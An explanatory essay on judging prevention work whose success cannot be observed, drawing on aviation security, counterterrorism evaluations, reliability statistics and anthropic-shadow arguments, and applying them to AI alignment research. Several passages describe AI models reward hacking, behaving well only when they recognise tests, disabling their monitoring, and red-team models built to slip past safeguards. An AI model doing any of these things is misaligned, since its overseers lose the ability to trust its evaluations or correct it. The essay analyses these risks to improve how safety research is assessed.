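# Judging alignment research when its success cannot be observed

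## Why the success of prevention is hard to see

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably act as their developers and users intend. Its purpose is largely to prevent disasters, which makes its success hard to judge. A funder choosing between two projects would like to know how much each one reduces the chance of disaster, but nobody can count disasters that did not occur. Evaluators of counterterrorism, disaster prevention and biosecurity (protection against natural and deliberate outbreaks of disease) have faced this difficulty for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have found ways around it, some better than others.

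No bomb brought down an airliner or a cargo plane in 2024, for example. Screening and intelligence work may have stopped the people who tried, or nobody may have tried, or somebody may have got past every safeguard and failed by chance.

Chance certainly helped keep an incendiary parcel from igniting in mid-air in 2024. Lithuanian investigators allege that on 19 July a group sent four parcels containing homemade explosive and incendiary devices from Vilnius, two of them to the United Kingdom by DHL cargo aircraft, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). One of those two caught fire at Leipzig airport. Investigators say its makers meant it to go off in mid-air, the German broadcaster DW reports. A DHL security director testified at the trial that X-ray screening had missed the device, according to the Lithuanian news agency BNS's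 *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026). The aircraft should have left at 5:30, and the parcel ignited at 5:43, just before loading. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he told the court. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service had already told lawmakers much the same, according to a dpa report in the Qatar Tribune (2024).

In 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off explosives in his underwear and failed. In 2010, officials acting on shared intelligence found two bombs in air cargo bound for the United States. No bomb brought down an airliner or cargo plane in either year, so the number of aircraft lost doesn't show that luck prevented a loss in 2009 and the security program prevented one in 2010. A year in which nobody tried is harder to identify, because a plot abandoned early leaves nothing to count.

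The expected number of bombings is the number of attempts, times the share that security fails to stop, times the share of the remaining devices that work. Suppose ten groups try, security stops nine in ten, and a device that gets through works one time in ten. The expected number is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If only one group tries and security stops nothing, the expected number is 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. An excellent security program and a worthless one can therefore have the same expected number of bombings. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) makes the related point that most terrorist attempts fail or get foiled, so studying only the successful ones gives an incomplete picture.

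### The preparedness paradox

Observers rarely consider all these explanations together. One common mistake is called the preparedness paradox. People prepare well for a danger, the preparation limits the damage, and people then conclude that the danger was never serious. Before the year 2000, for example, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. Little broke on 1 January 2000, and historians have since described the effort as an overreaction. Similarly, public discussion of acid rain and the damage to the ozone layer faded after governments greatly reduced both, and in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took that silence as a sign that they had never been much of a threat.

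The mistake makes prevention hard to fund. Prevention costs money now and its benefits are invisible, so a program that works well weakens the case for its own budget. The result is worse with levees. Once the floods stop, residents decide that the land is flood-free and build on it, so the flood that eventually overtops the levee does more damage than it would have done before.

This idea is easy to overuse, though, because anyone who runs a useless program can also cite the absence of disaster as evidence that it worked. The ozone case is convincing because there is other evidence. Chemists had worked out how certain industrial gases destroy ozone, and instruments had recorded the ozone hole, before governments agreed to restrict those gases. The lack of major computer failures in January 2000 does not by itself show how much of the Y2K repair work was necessary.

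### What alignment researchers do

Broadly, developers train a modern AI model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it into a helpful and honest assistant using human ratings, ratings from other models, and tasks that a program can grade. Nobody writes the model's behavior line by line, so developers have to find out afterwards how it behaves. A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a mild case. Evaluators found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were "reward hacking" on coding tasks, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

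Alignment researchers mainly worry about a failure of this general kind in a far more capable system with more access to the world. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* names mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples of the catastrophes the company's researchers hope to prevent.

Alignment researchers produce papers, software, training methods and tests, as other computer scientists do. Some design tests of how a model behaves under temptation or pressure. Others try to read a model's internal computations to see whether it gives good answers for the right reasons. Researchers in AI control assume that the model may be misaligned and surround it with safeguards, such as a second model that screens everything the first one reads and writes. Because people will soon have to supervise systems that know more than they do, researchers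 also look for ways to train a model well when its human graders make mistakes.

An engineer can test a fuse by overloading the circuit. Alignment researchers can't safely run the equivalent test, because it would give a highly capable and possibly misaligned system a real opportunity to do something catastrophic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives this as the reason the field has to work with proxies and lacks safe feedback loops. Every safer version of the test changes something that matters. A weaker model may behave well because it could not do much harm anyway. A simulated setting may not fool the model. A model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned has only the flaws they thought to give it. Anthropic asks what would justify widely deploying a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in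 the laboratory, a question that still has no generally accepted answer.

### Five reasons why outcomes give no feedback

The most obvious reason is that the events being prevented are rare. After suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in August 2004, no bomb destroyed another airliner until October 2015, over the Sinai. An agency that changed its screening rules in 2006 would have waited nine years for a single loss to learn from. Severe pandemics are rarer still, and misaligned AI has never caused a catastrophe. Rarity is least of a problem in disaster prevention, because a flood that is rare in one valley is common across a continent, and engineers can study many valleys.

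Even when events are frequent, evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the program. *From Input to Impact* (Romaniuk and Chowdhury Fink, 2012) describes a meeting in Ottawa where officials and academics discussed how to evaluate programs that try to keep people from becoming violent extremists. Success in these programs is a "nonevent", and the participants spoke of "measuring the negative". If recruitment falls, schools, police, aid agencies and diplomats may all have contributed, and it is hard to say which of them did. The proposed remedies were standard evaluation methods: gathering data before the program starts, or finding a comparison group. One aid agency had compared a community where it ran many projects with another of similar size and population where it ran few. Such comparisons are rare in counterterrorism, and Public Safety Canada reports an almost complete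 absence of high-quality evaluations. Evaluators can make these comparisons for local floods and outbreaks, but mostly not for a global pandemic. They also cannot make one for the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe, because there is no second world where developers skipped the research.

Delay affects all four fields in different ways. A levee may stand for decades before the flood it was built to hold back, and it may take ten years to learn whether participants in a youth program stayed out of violence. In alignment research, the number of years matters less than the difference between the systems researchers can test today and the ones they care about. Anthropic expects its research to matter most in worlds that AI development has already "radically transformed". A method can work on every current model and still be untested under the conditions its inventors designed it for.

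Success is also hard to see when opponents adapt or hide. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism* (2007) observed that policymakers often define success as an absence of attacks, although the group may simply be in a "waiting period". Casualties can even fall while resources shift toward something much more devastating. Prevention programs also provoke responses. Romaniuk and Chowdhury Fink mention extremists who worked to blunt governments' online messages against them. Rivers do not respond to prevention in this way. Biosecurity falls in between, since a virus evolves without planning, but a person who deliberately releases one does plan.

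This problem takes an unusual form in alignment research, because the system being evaluated may also be the opponent. A misaligned system that can tell tests from real use could behave well in the tests. A misaligned system could also pass without any hostile intent. Anthropic points out that whenever developers catch a warning sign, retrain the model and test again, they apply a little selection pressure in favor of models that pass the tests, and some of those models may be misaligned in ways the tests miss. Anthropic guesses that with many excellent and varied tests, a developer might repeat this cycle thousands of times without making the tests much less useful, but that with only two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be enough to cause a failure.

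The last reason is the size of the harm. Institutions survive most attacks and floods, and learn from them. DHL tightened its security rules after the fires of July 2024. People would also learn a great deal from a very bad pandemic, though the harm would be terrible. If a misaligned system killed most people or took control permanently, nobody could apply the lesson.

How much this matters for alignment depends on whether smaller failures come first. Anthropic is fairly hopeful, and its essay reports essentially no naturally occurring case in which a model was misaligned in a way that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is some comfort, but it has the same weakness as the airline record, because a misaligned model that nobody caught would not appear among the cases.

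### What evaluators look at instead

Evaluators who cannot observe the outcome have to rely on substitutes. The table defines the main ones and gives an example of each from air cargo and from alignment research. All the examples except the Leipzig parcel are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Air cargo | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure | How many dangerous items X-ray operators find in a year | A model's score on a test of honesty |
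| Process measure | A measure of how people do the work, whatever it achieves | Whether staff screen every parcel that the rules cover | Whether a developer finishes its safety tests before release |
| Near miss | An event that could have become the harm but did not | The Leipzig parcel, which ignited thirteen minutes after the scheduled departure | A model switches off its monitoring during internal use, and an engineer notices in time |
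| Red team | People assigned to attack or deceive a system in order to find its weaknesses | Hired testers try any route they like to get a device aboard | Researchers build a misaligned model to slip past a developer's safeguards |
| Planted test | A test in which the evaluator hides a known flaw or threat and records whether anyone finds it | A supervisor puts a dummy device in a container | One team trains a flaw into a model and another team looks for it |

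Process measures and near misses can support different conclusions about the same event. DHL screens its parcels by X-ray, so a process measure could have looked fine on the morning of the Leipzig fire. The near miss showed that the screening did not detect the kind of device that caused the fire.

### Feedback from earlier steps

People who work on prevention do get some feedback. The issue came up in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The discussion concerned charities that aim to improve the long-run future, for example by making human extinction less likely. One participant argued that this work has no concrete feedback loops, so an evaluator can do no better than examine people's track records and the quality of their reasoning.

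Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, thought this claim was much too strong. He agreed that averting extinction gives no usable feedback, "but projects have earlier steps". His own project looks for viruses in genetic sequencing data, and he listed questions it can answer now, including how much of a virus should turn up in the data if a given fraction of people carry it, which way of preparing samples gives the highest concentration of human viruses, and whether the software can recognize a known pathogen without information specific to it. He expected technical work on extinction risks to succeed most where feedback loops like these are solid and well connected to the risk itself.

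Nobody can test a detector on a virus that does not exist yet, but researchers can withhold what they know about an existing virus and see whether the method finds it. Planted tests in alignment research follow the same logic and have the same weakness, since the hidden example may not resemble the real thing. Anthropic concedes this about its own proposal for red teams that build misaligned models. If the red team cannot get a model past the safeguards, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the space of possible misaligned models is large.

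The participant Kaufman had answered agreed that the claim was probably too strong and that biosecurity may have unusually clear feedback, but said Kaufman's steps were still several layers of proxies away from the goal. To work out how much better detection lowers risk, researchers must also estimate how likely a catastrophic pandemic is, how likely the next one is to come from a known pathogen, how likely a marginal improvement is to catch a threat that would otherwise go unnoticed, and how much early warning reduces the damage. They can't get these estimates from laboratory results. If each of the four could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 81, even if the researchers have measured their detector precisely.

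This problem matters less for some funding decisions than for others. Two detection methods for the same warning system share all the later steps, so the uncertainty about those steps largely cancels, and the measured difference between the methods is a good guide to which one to fund. The uncertainty does not cancel when a funder compares a detection method with an AI safety project. A funder who insisted on solid feedback everywhere would also drift toward causes that are easy to evaluate, a worry that another participant raised with climate change and AI safety as the example.

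In the same discussion, one participant tried to fill in the whole chain for alignment research. He guessed that the field had put in 3,000 person-years so far, that this had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving alignment was half of what humanity needed to survive advanced AI. Those guesses imply that a year of work by an average researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe by a little under two in a million. He called this a terrible estimate, though better than nothing, and thought that ten hours of work could narrow it considerably. Someone replied by asking what "half of what humanity needed" even meant. A researcher could count the person-years, but no experiment on current models measures the 1%, which is the figure a funder most needs.

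## What a record without disasters can show

The easiest evidence to collect about a prevention program is that no disaster has happened yet. This record has some value, and under certain assumptions statisticians can calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. She can't conclude that the risk is zero. If every patient independently faces the same risk of death p, the chance that n patients in a row survive is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The convention is to find the value of p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

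(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The surgeon's 100 survivors therefore put an upper limit of about 3% on the risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges doctors to remember this formula, now called the rule of three, whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. The formula works well when n is above 30.

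The 3% means that if the risk were above 3%, a run of 100 survivors would have been less than 5% likely. It is not an estimate of the risk, and it doesn't mean that the true risk has a 95% probability of being below 3%. A surgeon who knows that very similar operations kill one patient in a thousand has good reason to expect a risk far below 3%, and her own 100 cases add little evidence.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes the usual practice on these grounds. It recommends using all the available information, advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative," and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. For instance, a hospital that compared operations by the upper limits on their death rates would prefer an old operation known to kill 2% of patients to a new one with no deaths in 100 cases, even if the new one were much safer.

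### Safety that testing cannot demonstrate

An engineer can also use the rule to work out how large a test she needs. To show that a failure rate is below p, she needs about 3/p trials without a failure. That number is manageable for common failures but impractically large for rare ones.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the American research organization RAND calculated how far a fleet of driverless cars must drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

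| Kind of failure | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in roughly six years. The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person dies, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

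Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for an airliner's critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

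Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting how the failure rate fell, and extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take around 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so the remaining ones take increasingly long to find. The exception is a system that receives few inputs in real use and that testers can run very fast. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing that would otherwise take a million years takes 16 months.

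Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who watches a program run for t hours without failing and has no other information about it. On their analysis, she should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 more, but only a 9% chance of lasting 10,000 more. Other information could raise these figures, but to end a 1,000-hour test believing that the program will probably run for a million hours, she must more or less have believed it at the start.

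### Twenty quiet years

A clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe, and even weaker evidence that a particular program made it safe.

Suppose a country has a 0.02 chance of a major attack each year without a counterterrorism program, and 0.01 with a program that works. An evaluator gives even odds that the program works. Twenty years pass without an attack. The chance of this is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, if the program does nothing, and 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, if it works. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the program works than if it does not) is 0.82/0.67, or 1.22. Multiplying even odds by 1.22 gives odds of 1.22 to 1, a probability of 55%. Twenty years without an attack should therefore raise the evaluator's probability that the program works by only five percentage points, even though a working program would halve the risk.

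Waiting longer doesn't help much. She would need about 290 quiet years to become 95% confident, and even a working program has only about a 5% chance of producing a record that long. A better program doesn't help much either. If it stopped every attack, twenty quiet years would be certain, and the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.67, or 1.5. Quiet years are strong evidence only when they would have been unlikely without the program. If the yearly chance of attack were 0.5 without the program and 0.25 with it, ten quiet years would give a likelihood ratio of 58.

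One attack would change her mind more than the twenty quiet years did. A single attack in twenty years has probability 0.27 if the program does nothing and 0.17 if it works, so her confidence that it works should fall from 50% to 38%. That is far from proof that the program failed, although a politician might treat it as proof right after an attack.

The calculation also favors the program, because it treats the danger without the program as known. Suppose there is a third possibility, that hardly anyone wanted to attack and the yearly chance of disaster was 0.001 with or without the program. If the evaluator starts by giving each possibility a probability of one third, twenty quiet years raise the probability that there was never much danger to 40%. The probability that the danger was real and the program useless falls to 27%, and the probability that the program works stays at 33%. The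 reasoning behind the preparedness paradox is therefore partly sound, because quiet years are evidence that the danger was small. People make a mistake when they ignore other evidence that it was large.

Alignment research is in a worse position than this imaginary program. If the AI systems of the past few years could not have caused a catastrophe whatever their developers did, there was almost certain to be no catastrophe with or without alignment research, and the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

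### Records that only survivors can keep

Unlike a patient's death, which the surgeon could have recorded, human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history misleadingly reassuring about the worst disasters, because people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived.

The effect also covers disasters that usually, but not always, kill everyone. Imagine 100 planets like Earth. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Fifty planets have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on five of them. With the fifty planets that had no eruption, that leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which only five, or one in eleven, have traces of an eruption. If the inhabitants took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption,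 their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows with the deadliness of the eruption. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence.

They accept that evidence from elsewhere can get around the problem. Astronomers estimate the danger from passing black holes by studying the galaxy, not by noting that Earth is still here. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the ages of planets. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late.

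The main objection comes from the philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that the survivors in the example have overlooked the evidence of their own survival, and that a long history without extinction is itself a sign that deadly eruptions are rare, which cancels the bias.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet have lived through eleven such periods and find traces of one eruption. They are comparing two theories, one that the chance of an eruption is one in two per period and the other that it is one in eleven. If they take their survival for granted, the geological record favors the higher figure by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving eleven periods is about 280 times more likely if the chance is one in eleven. Together, the record and their survival favor the lower figure, which is also the observed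 rate, by about 70 to 1.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who has watched Earth from a safe distance and would have survived to see it if everyone there had died. No selection effect distorts her view, so she can use the ordinary statistics. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions, and it's hard to see why he should reach a different answer just because he could not have watched his own extinction. Thomas concedes that his argument depends on the disputed question of how people should set their probabilities when the number of observers is a matter of chance. Still, his argument seems stronger than the opposing one, mainly because the Jill example is hard to rebut.

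The dispute matters much more for volcanoes than for AI. If Thomas is right, people can apply the rule of three to the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed and conclude that the natural risk of extinction is below about 1.5 in 100,000 per year. The equivalent record for AI is very short. Even if the risk had been constant and there were no selection effect, ten years without an AI catastrophe would put an upper limit of 26% on the yearly risk, which is too high to be reassuring.

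### From today's models to later ones

Uneventful use can show that today's models rarely cause serious harm. Suppose one model completes three billion tasks in a month and causes no serious harm. If the tasks are independent and any serious harm would have been noticed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious harm per billion tasks. That bound still allows for three serious harms if people give the model another three billion tasks next month. At any volume, a month without serious harm only limits the expected number in the next equally busy month to three.

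This limit applies to the same model doing the same kinds of work. The rule depends on p staying the same from one trial to the next, and p can change when the model becomes more capable, gets more access or has different incentives.

A model's clean record does not show that a more capable successor would be safe. A model causes a deliberate catastrophe only if it attempts one and succeeds, so a clean record limits the product of its attempt rate and its success rate, but neither rate by itself. Suppose the record shows that the catastrophe rate is at most one in a million tasks, and suppose today's model would succeed in one attempt in 100,000. The model could then be attempting a catastrophe in one task out of ten. A successor that tried just as often but succeeded half the time would cause a catastrophe in one task out of twenty. People would surely notice a model that tried this often,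 so failed attempts and other near misses can supply much more data than catastrophes do.

Giving a model new access changes the situations it faces. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Bridge builders can test a bridge with more weight than it will carry in use, but software has no comparable measure of stress. If a model has answered a billion questions harmlessly but has never had access to a company's bank account, its record contains no trials of whether it would misuse that access.

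Incentives are a bigger problem for the calculation, because they can keep the cases that matter out of the record. A model might behave well because it has nothing to gain yet from behaving badly, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. Either way, its past tasks are not a fair sample of its future ones. Even without such a strategy, copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. Software that stored the year as two digits could run correctly on thousands of computers for decades, but that record was no evidence of how it would handle 1 January 2000.

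An evaluator could treat whole models as the trials. Littlewood and Strigini considered something like this for software development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the evaluator knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that had released ten safe models, that is 11/12. Ten successes therefore prove little to someone with no other information, though the remaining 1/12 isn't a realistic estimate of the danger. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably optimistic, since it requires each new product to resemble the old ones and nobody had a convincing way to measure the resemblance.

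### What conservative Bayesian methods add

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs she can defend. She then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) applies this method to driverless cars.

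Suppose someone is 80% sure that a car fails on at most one trip in 10,000, and needs to know whether it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior assigns the other 20% to a failure rate just above one in 1,000, because trips without a failure do the least to rule out that rate. After 1,000 such trips, their confidence rises from 80% to 91%. This prior can't be criticized as a convenient choice, but they still need to justify the initial 80%.

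The method can also apply evidence from one setting to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With 200 clean summer scenarios alone, she can be 84% confident that the car meets the standard. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving soon stops raising her confidence, because her assumptions limit how high it can go.

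This is a sensible middle course between discarding old evidence and ignoring what has changed. For AI, though, the assumption that the new setting is "no worse" is usually what is in dispute. Greater capability and wider access create more opportunities for harm, so the change is more like going from summer to winter, and there are no data comparable to weather statistics to settle the question. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2026) keeps the car's software fixed and leaves changes to it for later work. Some of the research it reviews does cover changed systems, but the assessor needs grounds for thinking that the change was an improvement. If alignment researchers could show that a new model shares the safe properties of an old one, the old model's record would be much more valuable.

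Developers can also expand use in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could justify certifying an airliner after only about a thousand test flights. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, that record helps support the next six, with a larger fleet. This approach suits AI models whose failures are accidental and survivable, but it offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until the last stage, when it has the most access.

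Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing systems so that nobody has to depend on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate systems. By the rule of three, checking a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. AI control researchers have a similar aim, but they can't simply multiply the failure rates of the model and its safeguards, because the two may fail together. When separate teams of programmers wrote versions of the same software, the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

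## Comparisons of attacks and losses with and without a program

Twenty years with no attacks are weak evidence that a counterterrorism program works, partly because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. When attacks are frequent, evaluators can estimate that number from the years before the program began or from places that never had it.

Few studies have tried to compare attacks and losses with and without a counterterrorism program. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) reviews evaluations of counterterrorism measures for the Campbell Collaboration, which organizes reviews of evidence on social policy. The reviewers found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 showed signs of containing an evaluation. On closer reading, only 80 seemed to involve even a minimal one, and many of those merely described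 a program, asserted that it worked, or asked people how well prepared they felt. Twenty-one made at least a weak test of whether a program had an effect, and ten used moderately rigorous methods. Three of the ten were medical studies, which the reviewers set aside as a poor sample of medical research, leaving seven.

The standard for inclusion was not especially high. A study could qualify by comparing cases with and without the measure, by controlling statistically for other influences, or by tracking attacks before and after the measure began. Lum and colleagues did not require randomized experiments, because no study would have qualified. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler co-wrote three of the seven studies, and five of the seven relied mainly on the same chronologies of terrorism.

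The table gives the reviewers' averages for three kinds of measure, as changes in the number of incidents per period, usually three months.

| Measure | Incidents counted | Average change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | Yes |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.8 | Yes |
| Airport screening | Both together | −1.0 | No |
| Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats | Several kinds of attack | −0.5 | No |
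| Military retaliation, short term | Several kinds of attack | +15.3 | Yes |

The retaliation figure mostly reflects the American bombing of Libya in 1986. Attacks rose afterwards, but the increase was mainly in threats and minor bombings, and the studies found no discernible long-term effect. Only one of the seven studies examined harsher sentences for hijackers, and it found no discernible effect either. Lum and colleagues offer the averages only as illustrations, because the averages combine different periods and kinds of event.

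Averaging across different types of attack can hide a real effect. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976. The average in the table is close to zero partly because it includes kidnappings, assassinations and other attacks that fortifying embassies does not prevent.

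### Metal detectors and hijackings

Most of the seven studies used an interrupted time series. In this design, the researcher counts events at regular intervals for years before and after a measure begins, then estimates how much the count shifted at that point, allowing for its usual variation. Simply comparing the average counts before and after would be less reliable, because quarters with many events tend to follow one another, and a run of them can look like an effect of the measure.

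American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Until then, hijackings worldwide had averaged more than 16 per quarter. According to Sandler, they dropped at once by almost 11 per quarter, and the drop lasted.

Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, show how the method works for a different count, the number of international terrorist attacks per quarter in which somebody died. Leaving out the terms for other policies and political events, their equation is

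yₜ = 4.04 + 0.406 yₜ₋₁ + 5.62 Mₜ

Here yₜ is the number of fatal attacks in a quarter, yₜ₋₁ is the number in the quarter before, and Mₜ is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards. The estimated immediate effect of the detectors is an increase of 5.62 fatal attacks per quarter. Because about 41% of any increase carries over into the next quarter, the effect builds up to 5.62/(1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 more fatal attacks per quarter.

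This result is alarming but not very solid. When the two economists added 14 more quarters of data, the immediate effect shrank to 4.71 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Dropping two of the other terms made it barely significant again. The estimated effect of the end of the Cold War fell even more, from 6.77 to 2.50. A model with no policy terms, in which terrorism switched between a busy state and a quiet one, fitted the data better.

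Enders and Sandler give several reasons for caution about the design. Other events may happen at about the same time as the measure, so the measure's estimated effect may include theirs. An analyst who picks the dates after looking at the data can find a shift almost anywhere, and one who uses enough adjustable terms can fit any series. They still expected the fall in hijackings to hold with more data because it was so large and lasted so long.

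They were probably right, especially since it is clear how a metal detector would stop someone with a gun from boarding. Still, the estimate of 11 may overstate the detectors' effect. In February 1973, a few weeks after screening began, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and Cuba had been a favorite destination for them. Because the screening and the agreement began in the same quarter, quarterly counts can hardly separate their effects.

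### Where the attacks went

If hijacking a plane becomes harder, a group can take hostages somewhere else. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) looked for such changes by modeling several kinds of attack together, using data from 1968 to 1988. By their estimates, which Sandler later summarized, metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. After embassies were fortified, assassinations of diplomats and soldiers who had left the protected buildings also increased.

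On these figures, the detectors resulted in a net increase of about five incidents per quarter. Whether they did more harm than good depends on how an evaluator weighs hijackings against assassinations, since a hijacking can endanger more than a hundred people and an assassination may have a single victim. An evaluator who counted only hijackings would not have seen the need to weigh them against other attacks.

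Attacks can also move elsewhere. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected better-protected rich countries to push terrorism into poor ones. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) found no general shift of that kind, but it did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on American targets. The paper concluded that homeland security had made the United States more secure, but not necessarily Americans abroad.

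Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, question whether displacement is the normal result. They point to research on ordinary crime, where protecting one target often reduces crime against its neighbors too. They studied only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, a sensible restriction, since other groups had little reason to change their plans. They found displacement to some kinds of attack, target and weapon, and reductions in others.

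CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. But it warns that the results may not apply to today's airport security, because four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988 and the fifth used data that ended in 1996.

### More studies, but little agreement

Researchers published many more evaluations after 2006. *Dealing with uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) reviewed what these had added and concluded that the field had an "illusion of knowledge." Most of the work concerned Israel, Britain and the United States, and much of it dealt with a few controversial policies, especially the targeted killing of militants. Researchers often measured different things and so disagreed about whether a policy worked. One judged American drone strikes a success because they had killed many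 militants and several leaders, while others considered them a failure because they had killed civilians, helped militants to recruit, or damaged relations with Pakistan.

Van Um and Pisoiu recommend keeping the steps of a policy separate. To cut off a group's money, a government first passes a law allowing it to freeze assets, then freezes some. This may or may not leave the group short of funds, and the group may or may not carry out fewer attacks. Success at an early step is not evidence that attacks fell, and even a fall in attacks may have another cause. Israel, for example, used roadblocks, raids and a separation wall during the same period as targeted killings, so a researcher who compares attacks before and after a killing can't easily tell which policy made the difference.

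The number of attacks is a less clear measure than it looks. Van Dongen (2015), in *The science of fighting terrorism*, notes that a group in decline may launch a wave of attacks to show that it still exists. Deaths can rise because a group has become less competent. For example, the Provisional IRA's bomb on the Shankill Road in Belfast exploded too early, and its members failed to give timely warnings before two of its other deadliest bombings.

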